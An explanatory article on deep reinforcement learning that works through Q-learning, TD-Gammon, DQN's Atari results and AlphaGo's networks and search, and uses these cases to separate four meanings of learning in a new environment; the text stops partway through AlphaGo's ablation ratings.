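# Deep reinforcement learning and new environments: what DQN, AlphaGo and their successors show

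## How a machine learns from reward, and four meanings of "new environment"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program acts, receives some reward or none, and changes its behaviour to collect more, without being shown the right move. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Two systems from the company DeepMind made the approach famous: DQN, which learned Atari video games from the screen (2013–2015), and AlphaGo, which combined learned judgement with search and beat the best players of the board game Go (2015–2016).

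People have cited DQN and AlphaGo as evidence that machines can learn in new environments. The strength of that evidence depends on what "new environment" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, which differ in what a program keeps from its earlier training and how much practice it gets.

### Agents, rewards and values

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a position on a board, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. In a board game the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 at every earlier step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

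A good policy earns a high total over time, and most methods count later rewards for less than early ones. The discounted return from step *t* is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes on the next step, as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 a step after that. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours short routes over long ones.

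Rewards often come late. A player who loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 12, and the final score alone does not show where. Most of the methods in this field deal with the delay through a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from a state or from an action taken in it. The second kind of estimate is a Q-value, written Q(s, a). The true values under the best possible policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

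$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state *s′* that follows. The symbol E stands for an average over possible outcomes, since the same action may lead to different states. An agent that had these values could take the action with the highest value each time, without ever needing to look ahead.

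### Q-learning by hand

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the equation into a procedure. After every step the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the value estimate. As an example, an agent starts in square A of a corridor with three squares, A, B and a goal, and can step left or right. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. In this example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and all values start at 0.

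On its first run the agent happens to walk right twice. The step from A to B earns nothing and leads to a square whose values are all 0, so the value of "right" in A stays at 0. The step from B to the goal earns 1, so the value of "right" in B rises from 0 to 0.5, halfway to 1. On a second run along the same path, the step from A still earns nothing, but it now leads to a square worth 0.5. The new target for "right" in A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its value moves halfway there, to 0.225. The value of "right" in B rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

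| After run | "Right" in A | "Right" in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0.9 | 1 |

Knowledge of the reward spreads backwards, at first by one square per run. Even in this small example, the agent's estimates are still well below the true values after four runs. A task with thousands of steps between action and reward needs much more practice.

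The example assumed that the agent walked right, but with every value at 0 it had no reason to. An agent that broke ties by going left would stay in A forever. Even after finding the reward of 1, an agent that always took the highest-valued action could miss something better. If a door to the left of A led to a reward of 5, the agent would keep collecting its 1 and never find the door. This is the conflict between exploration (trying things to learn about them) and exploitation (using what one knows). Under a common compromise, the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

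Q-learning is *model-free*: the agent averages over what happens to it without building a description of how the corridor works. A *model-based* agent has, or learns, a way to predict the next state and reward. Given the layout of the corridor, it could calculate 0.9 and 1 without taking a step. Chess and Go programs have a perfect model because the rules determine exactly what each move does, but a robot in a kitchen has no such model.

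The corridor needs a table of four numbers. Backgammon would need an entry for each of more than 10²⁰ positions, as Tesauro (1995) estimates in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, and an agent would visit almost none of them twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced DQN, calls separate estimates for every situation "totally impractical". An agent can instead use a function that calculates a value from a description of the state and a limited set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Correcting the estimate for one state changes the weights, which also changes the estimates for similar states, so the agent can judge positions it has never met.

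### What the field believed before 2013

The best early demonstration was TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Tesauro built at IBM. Its neural network estimated the outcome of the game from the position on the board. At each turn the program scored the position that every legal move would produce and played the best one, for both sides, so that it learned entirely from games against itself. After each move it adjusted the weights *w* by

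$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here Y is the network's estimate at a given move, and ∇Y measures how much each weight contributed to it. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back in the game a correction reaches. As in the corridor, each estimate moves towards the one that follows it, and at the end of the game the real result replaces the next estimate.

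The network's weights started out random, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, while human games usually take 50 to 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw position matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The versions that later played champions also received Neurogammon's hand-designed features as input, so they started with some human knowledge of the game.

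Those results were close. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. In a game with dice, so few games cannot show which of two nearly equal players is stronger. The change in how experts played is better evidence of the program's strength. The program rated an opening move that had been standard for 30 years as inferior, a few top players tried the alternative, and the old move almost disappeared from tournaments. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's highest-rated players, told Tesauro that the machine learned from experience in much the way people do. He also noted that it could play many more games than a person can, which matters a good deal when comparing the two.

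Tesauro was cautious about whether the method would work as well in other games, largely because backgammon uses dice. Random rolls lead self-play into a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, a program playing itself may explore only a small range of positions and learn a bad strategy that happens to work against itself. Dice also help to bring games to an end even when the moves are random, so the program receives a reward, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. In backgammon, simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" are also enough for better than beginner's play, and the network learned those first. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it. Tesauro suggested adding artificial randomness to games without dice, and reported encouraging early work by others on chess, Go and Othello.

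According to Mnih and colleagues, attempts to apply the method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that game programmers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that a number of master's theses had confirmed this. But these failures were limited to one method on the computers of the time, and they left open what larger networks and more training might do.

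Another worry was that Q-learning's estimates can grow without limit when all states share the same weights, because it adjusts them towards targets that contain its own estimates. Suppose a function has one weight *w*, and values a first state at *w* and a second at 2*w*. The first leads to the second, and there is no reward anywhere, so both true values are 0. With the discount and learning rate from the corridor, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*. The error is 0.8*w*, and the update multiplies the weight by 1.4. Starting from 1, the weight goes to 1.4, 1.96, 2.74 and so on, because each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. Practice in the second state would pull the weight back down, but Q-learning can learn about one policy from experience gathered under another, and then nothing guarantees the right mix of practice. Mnih and colleagues report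 that results like this led most researchers to use linear functions, which are simple weighted sums with better guarantees, instead of neural networks.

### Four things that "learning in a new environment" can mean

After many runs, the corridor agent's values are close to 0.9 and 1. We then change the corridor so that stepping left from A ends the run with a reward of 1, and stepping right from B only bumps into a wall. Whether the agent can "learn in the new environment" has four possible answers, depending on what the phrase means.

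*Retraining from scratch* erases the table of learned values and runs the same algorithm again. Q-learning passes this test easily because nothing in the procedure depends on where the goal is. Similarly, a training college can use the same teaching methods to turn one apprentice into a plumber and another into a baker, though neither can do the other's job. Evidence for this ability must show that one algorithm, with its settings fixed in advance, does well on many different tasks, and must report how much practice each task took. DQN's Atari scores are this kind of evidence about the algorithm, but they don't show what any one trained network could do in a game it had not practised.

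To test *transfer without further learning*, we put the trained agent into the altered corridor with its table frozen. It walks to B and pushes against the wall indefinitely. A person who drives an unfamiliar hire car safely out of the car park has managed this kind of transfer. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets a strict standard: the test environments must differ from the training ones, and the agent may not train in them or receive data from them beforehand. In Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and then test it on the full range. The drop in score between training and test is the generalisation gap. An agent that plays at random in both has a gap of zero, so a small gap is evidence of transfer only if the test score is also good.

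Much of the field did not test agents in new environments. Kirk and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks, including Atari, score an agent in exactly the environment where it trained. Other parts of machine learning normally use separate test data. In classical reinforcement learning, "generalisation" meant coping with unseen states of the same environment, as TD-Gammon did with new backgammon positions. A reader can easily mistake that for coping with a new game.

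*Fast learning* allows the finished agent a little practice, as when someone loses two rounds of an unfamiliar card game and plays sensibly in the third. The field that aims at this is meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual goal as a policy that can adapt to any new task from a given range with as little data as possible. Good evidence therefore includes the agent's score on each successive attempt at tasks absent from training. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark for such methods, adds that the agent should improve much faster than an ordinary algorithm that starts from nothing.

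How new the tasks are matters as much as how fast the agent learns them. *Meta-World* draws its training and test tasks from the same distribution, and quick adaptation is possible only where tasks share some structure. An agent that has practised in hundreds of corridors, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right, needs at most two attempts in the next corridor. This learning is fast but very narrow, because the agent only has to find out which side the goal is on.

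An agent can learn quickly without changing its network's weights if its policy takes its whole history as input, because earlier attempts can then guide later ones. This is known as *in-context learning*. An agent with frozen weights may therefore still learn during a test. Distinguishing transfer from fast learning requires checking whether the agent had any practice in the new environment before scoring began.

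In *continual learning*, the agent keeps learning one task after another, with no final version, and has to retain both its old skills and its ability to learn new ones. For example, a person might learn Spanish and then Portuguese, still speak Spanish, and be able to go on to learn Italian. To show that an agent can do this, researchers have to train it on a long sequence of tasks without resetting it, retest it on the early tasks, and check that it learns the latest one about as quickly as a new agent would.

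The corridor agent does badly here too. If it keeps learning in the altered corridor, each bump against the wall lowers the value of "right" in B by 5 per cent. Repeated 5 per cent cuts never bring that value down to 0, which is still the value of "left" if the agent has never tried it, so only a random exploratory step will get the agent away from the wall. It eventually learns the new route, but this overwrites the old one. If the goal is then moved back, the agent has to learn the first corridor again.

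## DQN, 2013–2015: one algorithm learns Atari games from the screen

The corridor agent kept its values in a table of four numbers. DQN, short for deep Q-network, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a video game's screen image and outputs a value for each joystick action. DeepMind tried it on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console with 128 bytes of memory and a one-button joystick. An emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment runs dozens of these games. In Breakout the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, in Enduro they drive a racing car, and in Seaquest they fire torpedoes under water. In the lecture slides *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025) considers Atari an attractive test because the games are fairly easy to simulate, need few actions and don't require difficult object recognition, yet many of them call for somewhat long-term behaviour.

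DQN received the screen, the changes in score and the set of available actions. The pixels that made up the ball were not labeled, and DQN had no description of what the joystick did. Researchers had combined Q-learning with neural networks before, but the method had a reputation for producing estimates that grew without bound, and much of what DeepMind added was meant to keep the learning stable.

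### From the screen to an action

An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, and the console draws it 60 times a second. To save computation, DQN converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so the network's input is the last four frames, or 28,224 numbers.

The agent chooses a new action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, which lets it play about four times as many games for nearly the same computation. In Space Invaders, this made the lasers invisible because of the interval at which they blink. Mnih and colleagues switched to every third frame for that game, the only setting they changed between games in 2013. Parr describes a more general remedy for flicker, which is to take the maximum of two adjacent frames at each pixel so that an object missing from one of them still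 shows up.

The network is *convolutional*, a type that researchers had already used with great success to recognise objects in photographs. Its first layer consists of filters that each cover 8 by 8 pixels and slide across the picture four pixels at a time. Each filter applies the same 256 weights at 400 positions, so if it learns to respond to a ball in one corner, it responds to a ball anywhere. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and a final set of 512 units draws on the whole screen. The 2015 version had three convolutional layers and about 1.5 million weights.

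The network's last layer outputs a Q-value for each action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game. DQN gets all these values from a single run of the network and can then pick the action with the highest. Some earlier designs took the action as an input, so they had to run the network once for every possible action.

At the start of training, DQN's weights are random and its value estimates are meaningless, so it chooses all its actions at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions falls steadily from 100 to 10 per cent, where it stays. This is the ε-greedy rule with a shrinking ε. It lets the agent sample the game broadly at first and later practise mostly in the situations that good play leads to.

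### Learning from stored experience

After every decision, DQN stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Its *replay memory* holds the latest million records. To learn, DQN draws 32 of them at random and adjusts its weights to fit that batch. Long-Ji Lin introduced this technique, called *experience replay*, in the early 1990s.

Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for using experience replay. First, each record can contribute to more than one update. The 2015 version draws a batch after every four decisions, so each record is used eight times on average before newer ones replace it. Drawing records at random also breaks up runs of similar frames. Consecutive frames of Pong are almost identical, so a network that trained on them in order would learn nearly the same thing from each. Finally, replay dampens a feedback loop between the agent's estimates and its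 training data. If moving left currently looks best, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen and, without replay, would train on little else. If its estimates then shifted to favour moving right, its training data would shift too, and the weights could get stuck or diverge.

Many of the stored records come from older versions of the policy, so DQN depends on Q-learning's ability to learn from them.

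For each record, DQN compares the network's current estimate with a better-informed target, as the corridor agent did, and tries to make the squared difference small:

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';w^-) - Q(s,a;w)\right)^2\right]$$

The average runs over records from the replay memory, *w* stands for the network's weights, and *w⁻* for an older copy of them. Suppose the agent knocks out a brick for a reward of 1. The discount is 0.99, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 2.0, and the network's estimate for the action the agent took was 2.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98, so the error is 0.48. DQN then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the estimate. The corridor agent moved its estimate halfway to the target each time, but DQN's learning rate is only 0.00025, because a large correction for one screen would disturb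 the values of many others. If the step ends the game, there is no next state, and the target is just the reward.

The older copy *w⁻* is the *target network*, which DeepMind added in 2015. In the 2013 version, the same weights produced both the estimate and the target, so every correction also moved the target. The 2015 version computes its targets with a frozen copy of the weights and refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps, so corrections between refreshes don't move the targets.

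The target network reduces the danger of runaway estimates but does not remove it. In the earlier example with a single weight, where one state had the value *w* and the next had 2*w*, every update multiplied the weight by 1.4. With a frozen copy at 1, the target stays at 1.8, and the weight settles there. After the next refresh it settles at 3.24, and then at 5.83. The weight still grows without limit, but by a factor of 1.8 per refresh instead of 1.4 per update. This was enough in practice. Mnih and colleagues had seen no divergence in any of their seven games even without a target network, though they had no proof that the method would converge, and Parr notes that DQN still has no guarantee of stability.

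DeepMind measured the contribution of both parts by removing them. It trained agents for 10 million frames on five games, tried three learning rates for each combination, and reported the highest average score. Parr reproduces the results from slides by David Silver, one of DQN's developers:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
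| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made the larger difference in four of the five games. In the fifth, Seaquest, the target network helped slightly more, and DQN scored almost three times as much with both as with either alone. In Breakout, the score without either was barely better than random play. Both are general training techniques and contain no knowledge of any particular game.

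Another change let DQN use the same settings for every game. Games keep score on very different scales, and a learning rate that suits rewards of 1 would be far too high for rewards of 1,000. During training, DQN therefore counts every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. The drawback of this *reward clipping* is that the agent can't distinguish a target worth 10 points from one worth 500, and may spend its time on the less valuable one.

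### Seven games, then 49

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games for 10 million frames each. Its average score was higher than that of every earlier reinforcement learning method on all seven, although those methods used hand-made visual features and DQN had only the pixels. Another method, which evolved its networks and used a hand-made object detector, scored 1,720 in its best game of Space Invaders, against 1,075 in DQN's best. Mnih and colleagues therefore reported that DQN beat all previous approaches on six of the seven games.

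Mnih and colleagues compared DQN's scores with an expert human player's median score after about two hours of playing each game. DQN did better in Breakout (168 to 31), Enduro (470 to 368) and Pong (20 to −3). It was far behind in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Seaquest; in Seaquest it scored 1,705 and the expert 28,010. The researchers attributed these failures to the need for strategies that extend over long periods.

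The paper that made DQN famous appeared in Nature in February 2015 as "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning". It extended the test to 49 games and trained for 200 million frames on each, which is 50 million decisions. At 60 frames a second, that is about 38 and a half days of non-stop play for every game, and it took about a week on one graphics processor. To compare games with different scoring, the paper used a *human-normalised score*, where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the level of a professional games tester:

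$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's own summary of the work, reports that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of the 49 games and passed 75 per cent of the human level in more than half. The full list of scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) puts the exact number at 29. DQN outscored the human tester in 23 of these games and reached between 75 and 100 per cent of the human level in the other six. It scored below 75 per cent in the remaining 20 games. The games below include the three best and the two worst.

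| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

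In Video Pinball the tester did only slightly better than random play, so the formula divides by a small number and gives a very large percentage, which reflects the tester's weak play as much as DQN's skill. The average over all games is 241 per cent, mostly because of a few such cases, so the median of 93.5 per cent is the fairer summary. DQN never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, which gives no reward until the player has made a long series of correct moves.

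After about 600 games of Breakout, DQN had learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. Kumaran and Hassabis call such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted", and the network's estimates of future reward support the description because they rose before the points were scored. They were about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 when the ball was about to break through, and above 23 once it had.

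Atari games are deterministic, so an agent that always starts from the same position could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To guard against this, DeepMind had the agent do nothing for a random period of up to 30 frames at the start of each game. A harder test starts the agent from positions that a human expert had reached, and there DQN's median fell from 93.5 to 47.5 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the harder test also allowed 30 minutes of play instead of five, but such a large drop suggests that DQN played much worse from positions that its own play did not lead to.

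### A bias in the targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues also found a flaw in the algorithm itself. The target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often the one with the largest upward error. If two actions are both worth 0 and the network values them at +1 and −1, the errors average to zero, but the maximum is 1 instead of 0. For *m* equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected overestimate is (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1), or 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for 18. Each inflated value then feeds into the targets for the states before it.

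The overestimates could change the ranking of the actions because the errors differed from state to state. Raising all values by the same amount would have left the ranking unchanged. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN addresses this by using the current network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. With nothing else changed, the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent. On the human starting positions it rose from 47.5 to 88.4 per cent, so part of DQN's weakness there came from the bias rather than an inability to generalise.

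Researchers are still working on overestimation ten years later. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN itself overestimates in every tested game except Montezuma's Revenge. The paper's variant reduced the bias in 42 of 57 games and scored 31 per cent higher overall, on the same human-normalised scale.

### How much did the network have to discover?

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the structure of DQN's network already contains useful assumptions about Atari games. Convolution treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, the four-frame input makes movement visible, and small filters suit the small clusters of pixels that represent objects in old games. They tested whether DQN had worked out for itself, game by game, what to look for on the screen.

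Liang and colleagues built these assumptions, one at a time, into a linear function, the kind most researchers had used before DQN. Earlier linear agents had divided the screen into tiles and recorded which colours each tile contained. Liang and colleagues added features for relative position, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, wherever the pair was on the screen. With the same amount of training as the earlier agents, this alone raised the score in Pong from −19 to 5. Training on as many frames as DQN raised it to 10.9. Features that compared the current screen with the one five frames before brought it to 18.9, the same as DQN's score, and grouping adjacent pixels of one colour into "blobs" raised it to 20.1.

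Liang and colleagues ran the final version 24 times on each of the 49 games. Its middle run passed the 75 per cent mark in 20 games and its best run in 34, against DQN's 29. Neither figure is quite comparable with DQN's, because DeepMind reported only one run per game, which left DQN's usual performance unknown. DeepMind also tested the network at 50 points during training and kept the best version, which hides any later collapse. In the game Up 'n Down, many of the linear agent's runs improved steadily and then plunged without recovering. Liang and colleagues judged their method competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall, which seems fair. It also needed much less computation, making 56 to 300 decisions a second on an ordinary processor on which DQN made about five.

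So much of DQN's success came from assumptions that its designers built in and that suited almost all Atari games, and less than one might think came from what the network learned about each game. But the linear features came after DQN and copied its design, and blobs of a single colour would be of little use in photographs, where convolutional networks work well. DQN also kept a clear lead in some games, particularly shooting games and those that need a view of the whole screen. It scored 57,997 in Star Gunner, where the linear agent averaged 1,228, though the linear agent led in Frostbite by 3,390 to 328.

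### One algorithm, 49 networks

DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings in all 49 games. It chose the settings by an informal search on five of them: Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider. The other 44 therefore tested whether the settings carried over. DQN passed the 75 per cent mark in 25 of those 44 games (57 per cent), almost the same share as in the full set, so tuning to particular games does not explain the result.

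DQN did get a little game-specific help. Liang and colleagues object that it received only the actions that have a distinct effect in a given game, and that during training it treated the loss of a life as the end of the game, which may have taught it to avoid dying. It matters much more for the question of new environments that DeepMind trained a separate network from random weights for every game, so the one that dug tunnels in Breakout had no training on Pong. Kumaran and Hassabis write of a "general purpose learning agent" that worked "out of the box", which is accurate if the agent is the learning algorithm, but no single network could play all 49 games.

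DQN is thus strong evidence for *retraining from scratch*, but its scores don't measure *transfer* to another game. Even within a game, it had trouble with the human starting positions, and Parr lists among its weaknesses that irrelevant added graphics can make it behave strangely. It also didn't show *fast learning*, since it had more than five weeks of play per game, while the human expert in 2013 had about two hours. Its design hinders *continual learning* because the replay memory holds only a million decisions, or about 18 and a half hours of play. Within a day of moving on to a second game, the network would have no experience of the first left to practise on.

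## AlphaGo, 2015–2016: learned judgement combined with search

DQN chose each action from a single run of its network, without looking ahead. In Go, the benefit of a move may appear only a hundred moves later, and the opponent is trying to prevent it, so a quick judgement of the position is rarely enough. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, also used convolutional networks, but it fed their outputs into a search through possible continuations.

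### Why Go resisted older methods

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and gets a fixed number of points, the *komi*, in compensation.

Go has no hidden information and no element of chance, so a program could in principle find perfect play by following every line to its end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess.

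Go was hard for computers because of this scale, and also because no one had found a formula that worked for scoring its positions. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), by a Cornell University lecturer in reinforcement learning, calls scale the only technical problem with Go. But chess is also far too large to search to the end, and IBM's Deep Blue still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the position with a hand-written formula. Counting the pieces already gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go, all stones are alike, and a group's worth depends on whether it will survive, which may depend on stones on the other side of the board.

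From 2006, Go programs got around this with *Monte Carlo tree search*. To judge a position, the program plays it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and averages the results. Each playout is called a *rollout*. The program then runs more rollouts on the moves that have done well so far. The best of these programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, reached 6 dan on the online server KGS, a strong amateur level. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, top professionals could still beat such programs after giving them a three-stone head start. The same notes explain that if only one narrow line of play wins, random moves will usually miss it, and the average will be wrong.

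### Learning from people, then from self-play

DeepMind started with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 human games, played on the KGS Go server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. For each position, a *policy network* with 13 layers gave every legal move a probability, and training raised the probability of the move the human had played. This is supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer and there is no reward. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The most accurate version predicted the human's move in 57.0 per cent of the positions held back for testing, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from another group.

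That version was too slow to use. It averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The network that AlphaGo used took 5 milliseconds and predicted 55.4 per cent of human moves. When the two networks played each other without any search, the slower one won 69 per cent of the games. When both guided a search within the same time limit, it won only 5 per cent.

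Each rollout takes hundreds of moves, so even 5 milliseconds per move was too slow. DeepMind trained a much simpler *rollout policy*, a weighted sum of small local patterns, on 8 million positions from another server. It predicted only 24.2 per cent of human moves but picked a move in 2 microseconds.

Reinforcement learning came next. DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, drawn at random from a growing pool. The variety of opponents kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its current self, a danger that Tesauro had seen in self-play without dice. After each game, the program adjusted the network's weights ρ for every move played:

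$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here *p* is the probability that the network gave to the move, and *z* is +1 if the player who made it went on to win and −1 if they lost. A win makes all the winner's moves slightly more likely, including the bad ones, but over many games such errors tend to average out. If a player wins 60 of the 100 games in which it makes a certain move, 60 updates raise the move's probability and 40 lower it. This method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Unlike Q-learning, it changes the policy directly and does not need to estimate the value of each action.

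After 1.28 million games, which took a day, the improved policy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the imitation policy. Without using search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The imitation policy won 55 per cent against Pachi in a tournament run by Silver and colleagues, where Pachi ran more simulations. Self-play helped a good deal, but Dean greatly overstates the gain by comparing the 85 per cent with 11 per cent for the imitation policy. Silver and colleagues give the 11 per cent for an earlier supervised network.

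AlphaGo's search also needed an estimate of who was winning, so DeepMind trained a *value network*, which takes a position and outputs a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). The first version, trained on the human games, failed because it memorised them. Those games supplied millions of positions but only 160,000 results. The roughly 184 positions in each game shared one result, and each position differed from the next by a single stone. The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

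DeepMind then generated 30 million games of self-play and kept only one position from each. The imitation policy played up to a random point, the program made one random legal move for variety, and the improved policy played the rest. Each training example paired the position just after the random move with the game's final result. Trained on these examples, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it was no longer memorising. A single run of the network was almost as accurate as averaging many rollouts by the improved policy, and used a 15,000th of the computation.

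The two stages of self-play totalled more than 31 million games. A person playing five games a day would need about 17,000 years to play that many.

### The search, step by step

On its turn, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the tree stores the prior probability *P* from the policy network, the number of visits *N* so far, and the average value *Q* of the results. The program then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

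1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move at each point, by a rule given below, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* Once a move at the edge has had about 40 visits, the program adds the position after that move to the tree. The policy network runs once on the new position and supplies the priors for the moves available there.
3. *Evaluation.* The value network scores the position at the edge, and the rollout policy plays it out to the end. The program averages the two results.
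4. *Backup.* It goes back along the path, adds 1 to the visit count of every move on it, and includes the new result in each average. A good result for one player counts as a bad one for the other.

For example, suppose the value network scores a position at 0.4 but the rollout ends in a loss, −1. The evaluation is then −0.3. If the move that led there had an average of 0.2 over nine visits, its average over ten is 0.15.

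In the selection step, the program picks the move with the highest total of *Q* and a bonus *u*:

$$u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The sum counts the visits to all moves from that position, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The bonus is large for moves that the policy network favours and shrinks as the search visits them. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that two moves have shared 100 visits, so that the square root is 10:

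| Move | Value *Q* | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Bonus *u* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 81 | 0.6 × 10 / 82 = 0.073 | 0.573 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.1 | 19 | 0.1 × 10 / 20 = 0.050 | 0.600 |

The search visits B next. The policy network gave A a much higher probability, so A has had most of the visits, but B has had better results. If neither value changed, the search would visit B 18 times in a row before returning to A. AlphaGo itself used a constant of 5. With that constant, the same figures give A a score of 0.866 and B a score of 0.800, so AlphaGo followed the policy network's probabilities for longer. As visits accumulate, though, the values count for more.

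When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average value would be riskier, because a few lucky rollouts can give a rarely visited move a high average.

AlphaGo took its priors from the imitation policy because the search played better with it, even though the improved policy beat the imitation policy in four games out of five. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This could matter because a policy used in a search supplies a shortlist of moves, whereas one playing on its own needs only its first choice to be good. Under the selection rule, if self-play had cut the prior of a good alternative from 0.1 to 0.001, the bonus for that move would be a hundred times smaller, and the search might hardly explore it. The value network,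 by contrast, gave better results when trained on games by the improved policy than on games by the imitation policy.

### How much each part contributed

Silver and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and holding a tournament with five seconds per move. They rated each version on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning about 79 per cent of games.

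| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
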